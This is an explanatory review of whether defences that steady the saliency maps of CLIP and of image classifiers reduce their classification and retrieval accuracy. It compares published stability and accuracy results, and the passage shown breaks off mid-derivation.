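# Do defences that stabilise the saliency maps of vision-language models preserve classification and retrieval accuracy?

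## Saliency maps, their stability, and how a defence's cost is measured

A vision-language model relates images to text. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). People use CLIP to label photographs, to search image collections with written queries, and to process images in larger chat models. A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each region of an image by its importance to the model's output. CLIP's output is a match between an image and a text, so the map for a street photograph and the word "car" should highlight the car if the car produced the match.

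*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) showed that small changes to an image can move CLIP's heatmap without changing the predicted label. The paper did not test any defences.

An explanation-robustness defence is any change to the model, its training, the input or the explainer (the method that computes the map) meant to keep the map steady under small changes of this kind. Such a defence may reduce accuracy, because retraining CLIP to steady its maps also changes the numbers it uses for labelling and search. Most users would be poorly served by a model with steady maps and worse labels. Few studies measure map stability and accuracy on the same model, so it matters which of the two a given result concerns.

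### How CLIP classifies and retrieves

CLIP consists of two encoders. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the text encoder turns a phrase into an embedding of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs, so that pairs that belong together get a high score and mismatched pairs a low one. The score is the cosine similarity of the image embedding F_I and the text embedding F_T:

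cos(F_I, F_T) = (F_I · F_T) / (‖F_I‖ ‖F_T‖)

It equals 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Their lengths cancel out.

Zero-shot classification needs only this score. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure: the user writes a prompt of the form "A photo of …" for every class, embeds all the prompts, and picks the class whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's. It is called "zero-shot" because the model gets no training on the task. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports 76.2% accuracy for this procedure on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes.

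Image-text retrieval uses the same cosine similarities to rank captions for an image, or images for a caption. The usual measure is Recall@K, the share of queries whose correct match is among the first K results. If 1,000 photographs are used as queries and the right caption appears in the top five for 800 of them, Recall@5 is 80%. The original CLIP paper reports Recall@1, @5 and @10 on Flickr30k and MS-COCO, two collections of captioned photographs that most later work also uses.

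Zero-shot accuracy is not a substitute for Recall@K, because a defence can preserve an image's label and still change its rank in a search, even though both depend on the same cosine score. Suppose that photograph A has a cosine of 0.30 with "dog" and 0.20 with "cat", and photograph B has 0.28 and 0.20. If a defence lowers both of A's cosines by 0.04 and leaves B's unchanged, A is still labelled "dog", but a search for "dog" now ranks B above A. The label depends only on how the texts compare for one image, so an equal shift in all of that image's cosines does not affect it, but the shift can change how the image ranks against others in a search by caption.

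### The main kinds of saliency map

Most work on CLIP's maps uses a vision transformer (ViT) as the image encoder. A ViT cuts the image into square patches and processes them together with one extra element, the class token, whose final state becomes the image embedding. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, ViT-B/32, which has patches 32 pixels wide, gives a 7 by 7 grid, and ViT-B/16 gives a 14 by 14 grid. The patches influence the class token through attention, layer by layer, but their own outputs in the last layer are not used to compute the match score. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) stresses this point, which complicates several of the maps below.

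A **patch-text similarity** map assigns each patch the cosine similarity between its embedding and the text's, which takes a single forward pass. Because CLIP's training never used the final patch outputs directly, background patches can score higher than the object. Two methods try to fix this. MaskCLIP passes the last attention layer's "values", an intermediate quantity, through the remaining linear layers, and CLIP Surgery changes the encoder's structure. Zhao and colleagues object to all such maps, arguing that a patch may resemble the text without having contributed to the image-text score.

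**Input gradients.** Here the question is how much the score would change if one input value changed slightly. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, define the importance of input value j as

I_j = |∂S/∂x_j| / Σ_i |∂S/∂x_i|

where S is the score of the predicted class before the softmax. For CLIP, S would be the cosine with the chosen text. The division makes the map sum to 1, so that it records relative importance only. A gradient is a slope, and the slope of a function can change sharply between two neighbouring points at which its height is nearly the same. A gradient map can move for this reason while the score hardly does.

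Grad-CAM weights each channel of a layer inside the network by the gradient of the score, averaged over all positions, and then adds up the weighted channels. In a ViT-based CLIP, the last layer's patch outputs have no gradient, so Zhao and colleagues used the layer before it. The resulting maps highlighted the object but also unrelated points.

Raw attention maps show how much weight the class token gives to each patch in the last layer, and a variant called Rollout combines the attention from all layers. Neither depends on the text, so "dog" and "car" get the same map for a given image. In CLIP, a few patches also receive nearly all the weight.

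**Grad-ECLIP.** Zhao and colleagues' own method combines attention with gradients. The importance of patch i is

H_i = ReLU(λ_i Σ_c w_c v_ic)

in which v_ic is the value of patch i in channel c of the last attention layer, and w_c is the gradient of the match score with respect to that layer's output for the class token. The factor λ_i is the similarity between the class token and patch i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1; the authors use it in place of the normal attention weight because the latter is too sparse. The ReLU discards patches that count against the match.

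Masking methods such as RISE cover random parts of the image and record how the score changes. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) warns that these explanations depend on what replaces the covered region (black, noise or blur) and are often unstable. Masking methods are also slow. On one graphics card, Zhao and colleagues timed RISE at 6.2 seconds per image and Grad-ECLIP at 0.017 seconds.

A training method that stabilises input gradients does not necessarily stabilise attention maps, which are computed from different quantities in the same network. Stability results for one explainer therefore need to be tested again before they are applied to another.

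### Stability, localisation and faithfulness

Map stability is how little the map changes when the image changes slightly. A common measure takes the k highest-scoring patches before and after the change and computes their intersection-over-union (IoU), the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. On a 7 by 7 grid with k = 10, two top-10 sets that share 6 patches have a union of 10 + 10 − 6 = 14, so the IoU is 6/14, or 0.43. Ghorbani and colleagues count only the size of the intersection, which for the same two maps would be 0.60 as a share of k. Papers use both measures, and the two are easy to confuse. For comparison, two random sets of 10 patches out of 49 share about two on average, which gives an IoU of around 0.11.

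How stable a saliency map appears can depend on the measure. For one CLIP model, ViT-L/14, Babadi and Karimipour report a top-k IoU of 0.47 between clean and altered maps and a rank correlation, which compares the order of all patches, of 0.77. A "soft" IoU, which compares the full distributions of scores, was 0.98. The soft IoU suggests that the maps barely changed, although the top-k IoU shows that a large part of the highlighted region did. CLIP's similarity maps are smooth, with small differences between patches, so a measure over the whole distribution misses changes in which patches score highest, even if a user looking at the hottest area would notice them.

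Localisation is how well a saliency map highlights the object named in the text. The Point Game score is the share of images in which the map's highest-valued point lies inside the object's outline.

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model uses. The deletion test removes pixels one step at a time, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and tracks the model's accuracy. If the map is faithful, accuracy should fall quickly. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order, and accuracy should rise quickly. Zhao and colleagues ran each test in 100 steps of 0.5% of the pixels, averaged the accuracy over the steps, and subtracted the deletion average from the insertion average. A higher score is better, and a negative score means the model was more accurate on average while losing the pixels the map ranked as most important than while gaining them.

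The table gives their results for an undefended CLIP ViT-B/16. The classification column uses top-1 accuracy over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with the true class as the text. The retrieval column uses Recall@1 for finding MS-COCO images from their captions.

| Explainer | Insertion minus deletion, classification | Insertion minus deletion, retrieval | Point Game | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
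| Raw attention | −0.134 | −0.046 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| Rollout | −0.128 | −0.065 | 0.14 | 0.030 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.074 | −0.069 | 0.18 | 0.011 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.40 | 0.012 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.070 | −0.037 | 0.58 | 2.94 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.137 | 0.033 | 0.89 | 0.017 |

These figures come from the paper that introduced Grad-ECLIP, and none of them measures stability. They do show that the explainers differ greatly even without an attack or defence, and that a ranking on one task need not hold on another, since CLIP Surgery beats MaskCLIP on classification but loses to it on retrieval.

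A saliency map can also localise an object well without being faithful to the model. CLIP Surgery covers the object's area better than Grad-ECLIP does (an overlap with the true outline of 0.35 against 0.29), but its faithfulness score on classification is about half as high. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to CLIP Surgery giving almost the whole object the same high value, so that deletion does not start with the pixels that matter most. A model may also rely on the background, in which case a faithful map should miss the object. The deletion test has a weakness too, because the removed pixels must be replaced with something, and the objection to masking methods in *Concept Regions Matter* seems to apply here as well.

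Accuracy also isn't a measure of how faithful a model's saliency maps are. Agarwal (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Visual-Language Model Explanations*, compared zero-shot CLIP with a version that had an extra classification layer, trained for the task in the ordinary way without a defence. On a dataset of car models, the extra layer raised accuracy from 58.67% to 78.26%, but the zero-shot model's maps had an 18.52% better deletion score. On photographs of people at work, the layer raised accuracy from 92.70% to 95.80%, and the zero-shot maps scored 5.44% better. Some of this gap may be an artefact, because the zero-shot maps explain a cosine and the others a probability. Still, a defence that leaves accuracy unchanged could have made the maps more or less faithful. A stable map can also be unfaithful, for example if it marks the centre of every picture.

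### Keeping the label and keeping clean accuracy

Papers on this subject often say that a change "preserves the prediction". The phrase is used for two claims, only one of which concerns how much accuracy a defence loses.

One claim, that a perturbed image keeps its label, compares two versions of an image on a single model. Ghorbani and colleagues call an explanation fragile if the altered image looks the same to a person and gets the same label, yet produces a substantially different map. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) gives an example from a ResNet, an ordinary image classifier. The model labelled two nearly identical pictures of a dog "bull mastiff", with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but their saliency maps were very different. This shows how the map can fail, but the example doesn't include a defence, so we can't use it to measure a defence's effect on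 accuracy.

The other claim is that a defended model keeps its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on unaltered images. Testing this means comparing a model with the defence to one without it on the same labelled test set. The comparison shows whether the defence preserves classification accuracy. For retrieval, the equivalent measure is Recall@K on unaltered images.

Whether a model keeps its labels under attack is independent of its accuracy on clean images. A defence could lower a model's clean accuracy from 70% to 55% while every perturbed image kept the label that the defended model gave its clean version, right or wrong. A model that gave every image the same label would never change a label under attack.

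Robust accuracy is the accuracy on images perturbed to cause errors. Schlarmann and colleagues define an adversarial image z, for an original image x with label y, as one that the model assigns to a class other than y and whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most the perturbation budget ε. A budget of 4/255 allows each colour value to change by at most 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

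*Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports clean and robust accuracy for CLIP and for two adversarially fine-tuned versions of it, TeCoA and FARE. Adversarial fine-tuning is further training on images perturbed to mislead the model. Here it used images from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and the perturbation budget was 4/255 in both training and testing.

| Test set | CLIP, clean / robust | TeCoA, clean / robust | FARE, clean / robust |
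|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.08 / 0.00 | 65.15 / 11.83 | 78.46 / 5.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.16 / 0.00 | 36.30 / 9.39 | 47.38 / 4.59 |
| STL-10 | 96.41 / 0.04 | 81.69 / 31.91 | 89.11 / 17.72 |

The cost of the defence is the drop in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 that drop is 19.9 percentage points for TeCoA and 6.6 for FARE, and on all three datasets the version that gained more robust accuracy also lost more clean accuracy. TeCoA would look clearly better if only robust accuracy were reported. The table includes no measurements of saliency maps, so it does not show whether either defence makes them more stable.

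### Why a tiny change in probability proves neither claim

Some papers report how far the class probabilities moved and take a very small number as evidence that the prediction is safe. With CLIP this can go badly wrong, because of a scaling factor in the step that turns cosines into probabilities:

p_k = exp(s · cos_k) / Σ_j exp(s · cos_j)

CLIP learns the scale s during training, and its developers capped it at 100. The scale does not affect which class ranks first, but it greatly changes the probabilities.

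Suppose there are 1,000 classes, with a cosine of 0.30 for the top class and 0.20 for each of the others. With s = 100, the top class gets a probability of about 0.96. Leaving out the scale (s = 1) reduces this to about 0.0011, barely above the 0.0010 for each other class. Even a cosine of 1 for the top class and −1 for the rest would only raise it to 0.0073.

If a perturbation swaps the top class with another, the label becomes wrong. Yet without the scale, no probability changes by more than about 0.0001, which looks like perfect stability. With the scale, the largest change is about 0.96. The label is guaranteed to stay the same only if the largest change is less than half the gap between the top two classes. Without the scale, half the gap is about 0.00005 in this example.

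A predicted label can change even when the class probabilities barely do. Babadi and Karimipour write the softmax for the class prediction without CLIP's scale factor. They tested four standard attacks on the label against each of two CLIP models. The label changed in all eight tests, but the largest change in any class probability ranged from 0.0014 to 0.0061. Counting the images whose top class changed is a more direct check than measuring changes in probability.

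Even if a correctly scaled probability did not change at all between two versions of an image, the model could be wrong about both, so this stability does not show how much a defence reduces accuracy. Measuring that reduction requires the true labels and a comparison of clean accuracy with the same CLIP model before the defence.

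## How penalties on unstable maps affect image classifiers

Researchers trained image classifiers to have steadier saliency maps before CLIP existed. These classifiers return one score for each label on a fixed list and have no text encoder, so they can't do zero-shot classification or image-text retrieval. However, several papers report both map stability and clean accuracy for the same trained classifier.

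### Why gradient maps are unstable

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered photographs so that a classifier's saliency map for one image copied the map of a different, randomly chosen image. To find the altered image x′, they minimised

‖h(x′) − h_t‖² + γ ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the map, h_t is the target map, g is the vector of class scores and γ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term moves the map towards the target and the second keeps the scores where they were. They ran this on 100 ImageNet images for each of six explainers, with a classifier called VGG-16. The maps came to resemble their targets closely for all six explainers. Every predicted label stayed the same, and the scores typically moved by about 0.001.

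Their explanation is geometric. All the images that get a particular score form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to that surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way, although the score is constant. Dombrowski and colleagues prove an upper limit on the change:

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀)

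Here p and p₀ are two nearby images with the same score, h is the gradient scaled to length 1, and d is the length of the shortest path between the images along the surface of equal score. λ_max is the sharpest curvature in the neighbourhood, so the map changes by at most λ_max times d. C depends on the network's weights. The path along a curved surface can be much longer than the straight line between two images, so d may be large even for images that look alike.

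The remaining factor, β, concerns the units that make up the network. Many classifiers use the ReLU, which outputs 0 for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and at that corner the curvature is infinite. The softplus function rounds the corner off:

softplus_β(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βx))

A smaller β rounds the corner more and lowers the limit on how far the map can move. The table shows one unit on either side of the corner.

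| Unit | Slope at −0.05 | Slope at 0.05 | Output at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 1 | 0.050 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.050 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.097 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.718 |

With β = 10, the slope rises only from 0.38 to 0.62, but the output at 0.05 is almost twice its original value, so stabilising the map has also changed the function.

The same thing happens to a whole map. Suppose a model takes images of two pixels, and its score is the sum of two units, one for each pixel. With ReLUs, the images (0.05, −0.05) and (−0.05, 0.05) both score 0.05. The gradient is (1, 0) for the first image and (0, 1) for the second, so all the importance moves from the first pixel to the second. With softplus units and β = 10, the gradients are (0.62, 0.38) and (0.38, 0.62), and the angle between them falls from 90 degrees to about 28. Softplus also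 raises the score of both images from 0.05 to 0.145.

Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this by using softplus only to compute the map, so the classifier's predictions don't change. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) tested softplus in the classifier itself. They trained a ResNet50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, then replaced its ReLUs with softplus units at β = 1. Its maps became almost perfectly stable, but its accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, which is chance for ten classes. A ResNet50 trained with softplus units from the start, so that its weights could adapt to them, reached 75%.

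### Penalising changes in the map during training

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, kept the ReLUs and changed the training loss instead. Their method, RAR for short, penalises the largest change in the map that an attacker could cause within the perturbation budget. It measures the change with integrated gradients, an explainer that adds up gradients along a path r(t) from one image x to another, x′:

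IG_i(x, x′) = ∫₀¹ (∂f(r(t)) / ∂x_i) · r_i′(t) dt

The result is a contribution for each pixel i, and the contributions add up to exactly f(x′) − f(x). Chen and colleagues take f to be the training loss ℓ, and for an image x with label y they minimise

ℓ(x, y) + λ · max_x′ s(IG(x, x′))

The maximum is over all images x′ within the budget, λ is the weight of the penalty, and the function s measures the size of the change.

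The penalty's effect depends heavily on s. If s is the plain sum and λ = 1, the penalty equals the largest possible ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x), and the whole objective reduces to the loss on the worst perturbed image. This is standard adversarial training, which aims to keep the classification correct. But positive and negative changes cancel in a plain sum. If one pixel's contribution is +0.5 and another's is −0.5, the sum is 0, even though the map has changed a good deal. The sum of absolute values is 1, so using it as s penalises this change.

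The sum of absolute values is never smaller than the plain sum, so the RAR loss with λ = 1 is never below the adversarial-training loss. A model with a low RAR loss must therefore have a low adversarial-training loss too. This means RAR protects labels as well as maps, but it will probably also lose whatever clean accuracy adversarial training loses. Chen and colleagues prove that the two objectives are identical for a single-layer network.

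For one photograph of a windflower, an ordinarily trained model kept 0.1% of its 1,000 most important pixels under attack, while two versions of RAR kept about 60%. All three models still classified the flower correctly. Chen and colleagues noticed that the penalty was still much larger than the ordinary loss when training stopped, and they suspect that current optimisers don't minimise the objective properly. If so, a better optimiser might produce steadier maps, but nobody has measured how much accuracy would fall.

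Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, object that RAR treats a change of a given size the same way on every pixel, and that it ignores the maps for the wrong classes. They add two terms to the loss. The first one deals with the wrong classes:

L_CACR = KL(U ‖ P_runner-up) − KL(U ‖ P_true)

P_true is the map for the correct class, rescaled into a probability distribution over pixels, and P_runner-up is the equivalent distribution for the most likely wrong class. U gives every pixel equal weight, and KL is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Minimising the term flattens the runner-up's map and concentrates the correct class's map on a few pixels.

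The second term, L_WACR, compares each pixel's contribution A on the clean image with the change ΔA under perturbation. When the change goes against the sign of A, the pixel adds |ΔA| to the loss, and otherwise it adds |A · ΔA|. For example, a pixel with a contribution of 0.8 adds 0.1 to the loss if its contribution falls by 0.1, but 0.08 if it rises by 0.1. A pixel whose contribution rises from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.01. The term therefore penalises changes less in pixels that contributed little to begin with, as long as the change has the same sign as the original contribution.

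Sarkar and colleagues compared ordinary training, adversarial training, RAR and their own method on four datasets: photographs of 17 kinds of flower, small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB). Each cell gives clean accuracy, then the share of the most important pixels that stayed in the top group under attack, both in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | RAR | Sarkar and colleagues |
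|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 86.76 / 8.12 | 83.82 / 55.87 | 82.35 / 66.33 | 83.09 / 69.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.86 / 39.01 | 85.73 / 46.12 | 85.44 / 72.08 | 85.45 / 81.50 |
| MNIST | 99.17 / 46.61 | 98.40 / 62.56 | 98.34 / 72.45 | 98.41 / 81.00 |
| GTSRB | 98.57 / 54.16 | 97.59 / 68.85 | 95.68 / 74.04 | 97.57 / 77.15 |

Every defence lowered clean accuracy, by between 0.8 and 5.4 percentage points. Most of this loss also occurred with adversarial training, which does not penalise unstable maps. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 5.1 points and improved map stability by only 7 points. Compared with adversarial training, RAR and the newer method improved stability by a further 26 and 35 points respectively, and each lowered accuracy by another 0.3 points. The exception was RAR on traffic signs, where it lowered accuracy by 1.9 points more than adversarial training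 did.

The table can't show how much a map penalty alone would reduce accuracy, because Sarkar and colleagues also train their models adversarially, computing the classification loss on perturbed images. The Flower figures are also coarse. All four accuracies correspond to whole numbers of images out of 136, which suggests a test set of that size. RAR and the newer method would then differ by only one image.

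A larger network gave a less favourable result. With WRN 28-10 on the Flower dataset, the method of Sarkar and colleagues raised the share of stable pixels from 38% to 95.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.91% to 90.31%. Adversarial training kept 92.64% accuracy and reached 81% stability. A third method, which trains the map to resemble the image itself, kept 93.21% accuracy at 80% stability. Accuracy therefore fell more between about 80% and 95.5% stability than between 38% and about 80%. On traffic signs with the same network, the accuracies of all three defences were within about 0.1 points of each other, roughly one point below ordinary training.

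Removing either of the two new terms barely changed clean accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy stayed between 85.43% and 85.45%, while stability fell from 81.5% with both terms to 78.8% with L_CACR alone and 79.1% with L_WACR alone.

L_CACR rewards a concentrated map and doesn't directly reward a stable one. A map could satisfy it by concentrating on the wrong pixels. As a check, Sarkar and colleagues asked ten people which of three maps was truest to the object. For the flowers, people chose the new method's map 70% of the time, RAR's 30%, and never the one from adversarial training. This shows that the new method's maps look right to people, which is a weaker property than faithfulness.

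These methods are also slow to train. For the Flower dataset, each weight update followed a seven-step search for the worst perturbed image, and each step used five gradients to approximate the integral. Sarkar and colleagues report that their method takes at most 20 to 25% longer to train than RAR. None of the methods adds time after training.

### Gradient penalties and high learning rates

If RAR approximates the integral by its first gradient only, it needs no search, and the objective becomes the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the size of the input gradient, λ‖∇_x ℓ‖. Mehrpanah and colleagues test the squared version under the name "explicit curvature regularisation". The name is a little misleading, since the penalty contains a first derivative and curvature is a second derivative. But near the end of training, the curvature of the loss with respect to the image is roughly a product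 of first derivatives, so shrinking the gradients shrinks the curvature too.

They compared this penalty with adversarial training, smoother units, and sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. They also tested their own method, implicit curvature regularisation, which adds nothing to the loss and only raises the learning rate.

A one-dimensional example illustrates the reasoning behind the high learning rate. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½aθ², where θ is a weight and a is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by (1 − ηa), so θ shrinks towards the minimum only if a < 2/η. Training can therefore settle into a minimum with a curvature of up to 400 at the ordinary ResNet50's learning rate of 0.005, but only up to 4 at the new method's rate of 0.5.

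This limits curvature with respect to the weights, whereas a saliency map depends on the image. Mehrpanah and colleagues connect the two with an earlier theorem:

c(x) · E‖∇_x z‖² ≤ E‖∇_θ z‖²

where z are the class scores, E is an average over the data, and c(x) depends on the sizes of the weights and of the signals in each layer. The first layer multiplies weights by pixels, so a network that reacts little to small changes in its weights also tends to react little to small changes in its input. The argument assumes plain stochastic gradient descent close to convergence and holds only on average. It also assumes that c(x) does not fall as the learning rate rises, which they checked on a small network.

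To measure sensitivity, they search for the perturbation that turns the map furthest:

R = max_δ ‖ e(x)/‖e(x)‖ − e(x+δ)/‖e(x+δ)‖ ‖ − γ‖l − l′‖

Here e is the map, and l and l′ are the class log-probabilities before and after the perturbation. The last part therefore discourages attacks that change the prediction. If the map turns by an angle α, the first part equals 2 sin(α/2), which is 0 for an unchanged map and 1.41 for a right angle. Lower values mean more stable maps. The table shows results on Imagenette for a ResNet50 and a ViT-B/16, both trained from scratch, with R measured on plain input gradients.

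| Training method | Clean accuracy, ResNet50 / ViT-B/16 | Sensitivity R, ResNet50 / ViT-B/16 | Passes per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% / 67% | 0.61 / 0.11 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Smoother units from the start | 75% / 63% | 0.10 / 0.07 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Smoother units after training | 10% / 59% | 0.00 / 0.06 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient penalty | 84% / 74% | 0.11 / 0.08 | 1 forward, 2 backward (one second-order) |
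| Adversarial training | 78% / 68% | 0.21 / 0.08 | 2 forward, 2 backward |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% / 66% | 0.30 / 0.10 | 2 forward, 2 backward |
| High learning rate | 83% / 73% | 0.10 / 0.07 | 1 forward, 1 backward |

Training with the gradient penalty took about four times as long as ordinary training, while the high learning rate added almost no time. For the ResNet50, an R of 0.61 corresponds to a turn of about 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. The ViT's maps were much steadier to begin with, so there was less room to improve them.

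In contrast to the results for RAR, two of these methods made the maps steadier and raised clean accuracy by 6 or 7 points. The gain is partly explained by the baseline, an ordinary ResNet50 trained at a learning rate 100 times lower than the one that worked best, because several of the other methods diverged at high rates. Raising the rate alone took accuracy from 77% to 83%, and the gradient penalty at the low rate reached 84%. That difference is smaller than the study's reported spread of 2 to 3 points. Adding a gradient penalty to a well-tuned model might therefore leave accuracy roughly unchanged. Imagenette's small size may also matter, because a penalty that smooths the function can reduce overfitting.

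Adversarial training did not reduce accuracy here, but it reduced accuracy by 3 to 5 points on flowers and clothing. The difference is probably due to the smaller perturbations used in training here, which were 0.0001 for the ResNet50 and 0.001 for the ViT. Sarkar and colleagues used a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, when training on Flower. The attack on the maps was also weak, with a budget of a total length of 1 over all the values in an image, or about 0.003 standard deviations per value if spread evenly. The sensitivities in this table can't be compared with the stability percentages in the previous one because the attacks differed greatly in strength.

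Other gradient-based explainers mostly followed the same pattern on the ResNet50. The gradient penalty lowered Grad-CAM's sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.09, and the high learning rate lowered it to 0.05. But sharpness-aware minimisation raised the sensitivity of integrated gradients from 0.10 to 0.16.

The ranking did not hold on smaller datasets. Mehrpanah and colleagues repeated the experiment on STL10 and CIFAR10, two ten-class sets of smaller images, using smaller ResNets and ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. The table gives the sensitivity R of plain gradient maps.

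| Training method | STL10, ResNet34 | STL10, ViT-Tiny | CIFAR10, ResNet18 | CIFAR10, ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Smoother units from the start | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Smoother units after training | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Adversarial training | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
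| High learning rate | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The gradient penalty made the ResNet18's maps less stable on CIFAR10, and on STL10 only adversarial training made ViT-Tiny's maps much more stable. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute the STL10 result to the dataset's small amount of training data, on which vision transformers don't converge reliably. The study tabulates clean accuracy only for the Imagenette models, so the effect on CIFAR10 and STL10 accuracy is unknown.

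### Attention maps behave differently

All of these methods target gradients, but many explainers for vision transformers use attention. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured both kinds of explainer on the ViT-B/16. The high learning rate left the sensitivity of raw attention maps at 0.14 but almost tripled that of Rollout maps, from 0.12 to 0.35. The gradient penalty raised both, to 0.23 for raw attention and 0.30 for Rollout. A user who looked at Rollout maps would have concluded that the two best defences in the Imagenette table had made the model worse.

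The proposed explanation is that a softmax makes each layer's attention weights add up to 1. If a layer can put nearly all of this weight on one patch, an attacker can try to move it to another, which would change the map completely. There is little to move if the layer has to spread its weight almost evenly. High learning rates allow more concentrated attention, which leaves more room for an attack. Adversarial training made raw attention steadier (0.10), but the weights were almost uniform, and a perfectly uniform map gives the user no information.

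Replacing the softmax with attention whose weights need not add up to 1 let the high learning rate work again. Raw attention's sensitivity fell from 0.47 to 0.33 and Rollout's from 0.29 to 0.17. Both stayed higher than in the ordinary softmax model, so the change mostly repaired a problem it had introduced. Pretrained weights also can't be reused after the change, which makes it impractical for an existing CLIP model.

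### What does not carry over to CLIP

Some of the defences have little to change in CLIP, because vision transformers normally use GELU, an activation function that is already smooth. Mehrpanah and colleagues had to build their ViT with ReLUs to test the effect of smoother units. Their ordinary ViT also spread its attention almost uniformly, with an average entropy of 5.26 out of a possible 5.27, whereas CLIP's last layer gives most of the weight to a few patches. The high learning rate is a method for training a network from scratch. Applied to a pretrained model, it could overwrite much of what the model has learned. Mehrpanah and colleagues leave pretrained transformers to future work.

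The penalties would need a new definition for CLIP. RAR penalises changes in the map for the loss on a known label, and a traffic-sign classifier has 43 labels, so training can cover every map a user might ask for. CLIP has a different map for every text, so steadying the map for "dog" on a set of training images does not guarantee a steady map for "a dog on a red sofa".

Above all, the accuracy figures cover only the task each classifier learned, because every model was trained and tested on images from the same dataset, with the same labels. An Imagenette model can only sort images into ten classes, so its 84% accuracy covers everything it can do. A CLIP model trained with the same penalty could keep its Imagenette accuracy but lose the ability to tell car models apart, and these experiments would not detect that. TeCoA had a similar loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100 after fine-tuning on Tiny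 ImageNet. Measuring this effect for a map penalty requires fine-tuning CLIP with the penalty, then testing it on datasets not used in the fine-tuning.

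## Adversarial fine-tuning that cleans up CLIP's saliency maps

Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, retrained CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet photographs to make its saliency maps cleaner, then measured its zero-shot accuracy on 13 other datasets. This is close to the experiment that the classifier studies left undone. The method perturbs each training image to shift its embedding, and trains the encoder to produce the original embedding anyway. TeCoA, FARE and a related method called PMG-AFT are instead meant to keep labels correct under attack. Their effects on accuracy are much better known than their effects on saliency maps.

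### How the training works

Training uses two copies of the image encoder. One stays frozen and supplies the original embedding I_x of each image x. The other, f, starts out identical and is the one that changes. The algorithm adds faint random noise z to the image, then searches for a perturbation δ that pushes the embedding away from I_x. The search takes ten steps, each of which can change a colour value by 1/255. The algorithm then adjusts the weights of f so that the perturbed image's embedding moves back towards I_x, and goes on to the next batch of images. As a formula, with an average over the noise z:

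min_f max_δ ½‖f(x + z + δ) − I_x‖² − h(δ)

The term h(δ) limits the perturbation. It is infinite if any value in δ exceeds the budget ε, and otherwise equals (η/2ε)‖δ‖², so a larger perturbation must move the embedding further to offset its larger penalty. In their main experiments, Gong and colleagues set ε to 4/255 and both η and the noise's standard deviation σ to 1/255.

The original aim was to stabilise the match score between an image and its caption, but this formula doesn't include any text. Because the text embedding has length 1, the score can't change by more than the image embedding moves. Keeping the image embedding stable therefore stabilises its score with any text, so the method needs no captions or labels. The method leaves the text encoder unchanged.

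Two passes over ImageNet took 34 hours on two graphics cards for ViT-B/16, and 94 hours on four cards for the larger ViT-L/14. The tuned encoder has the same structure as the original, so it runs at the same speed.

### Why this should make gradient maps sparser

Suppose that g_i is the slope of the match score with respect to input value i. A small perturbation δ changes the score by about Σ g_i δ_i. If an attacker can change each value by at most ε, the best strategy is to move every value by the full ε in the direction of its slope, which changes the score by

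ε · Σ |g_i|

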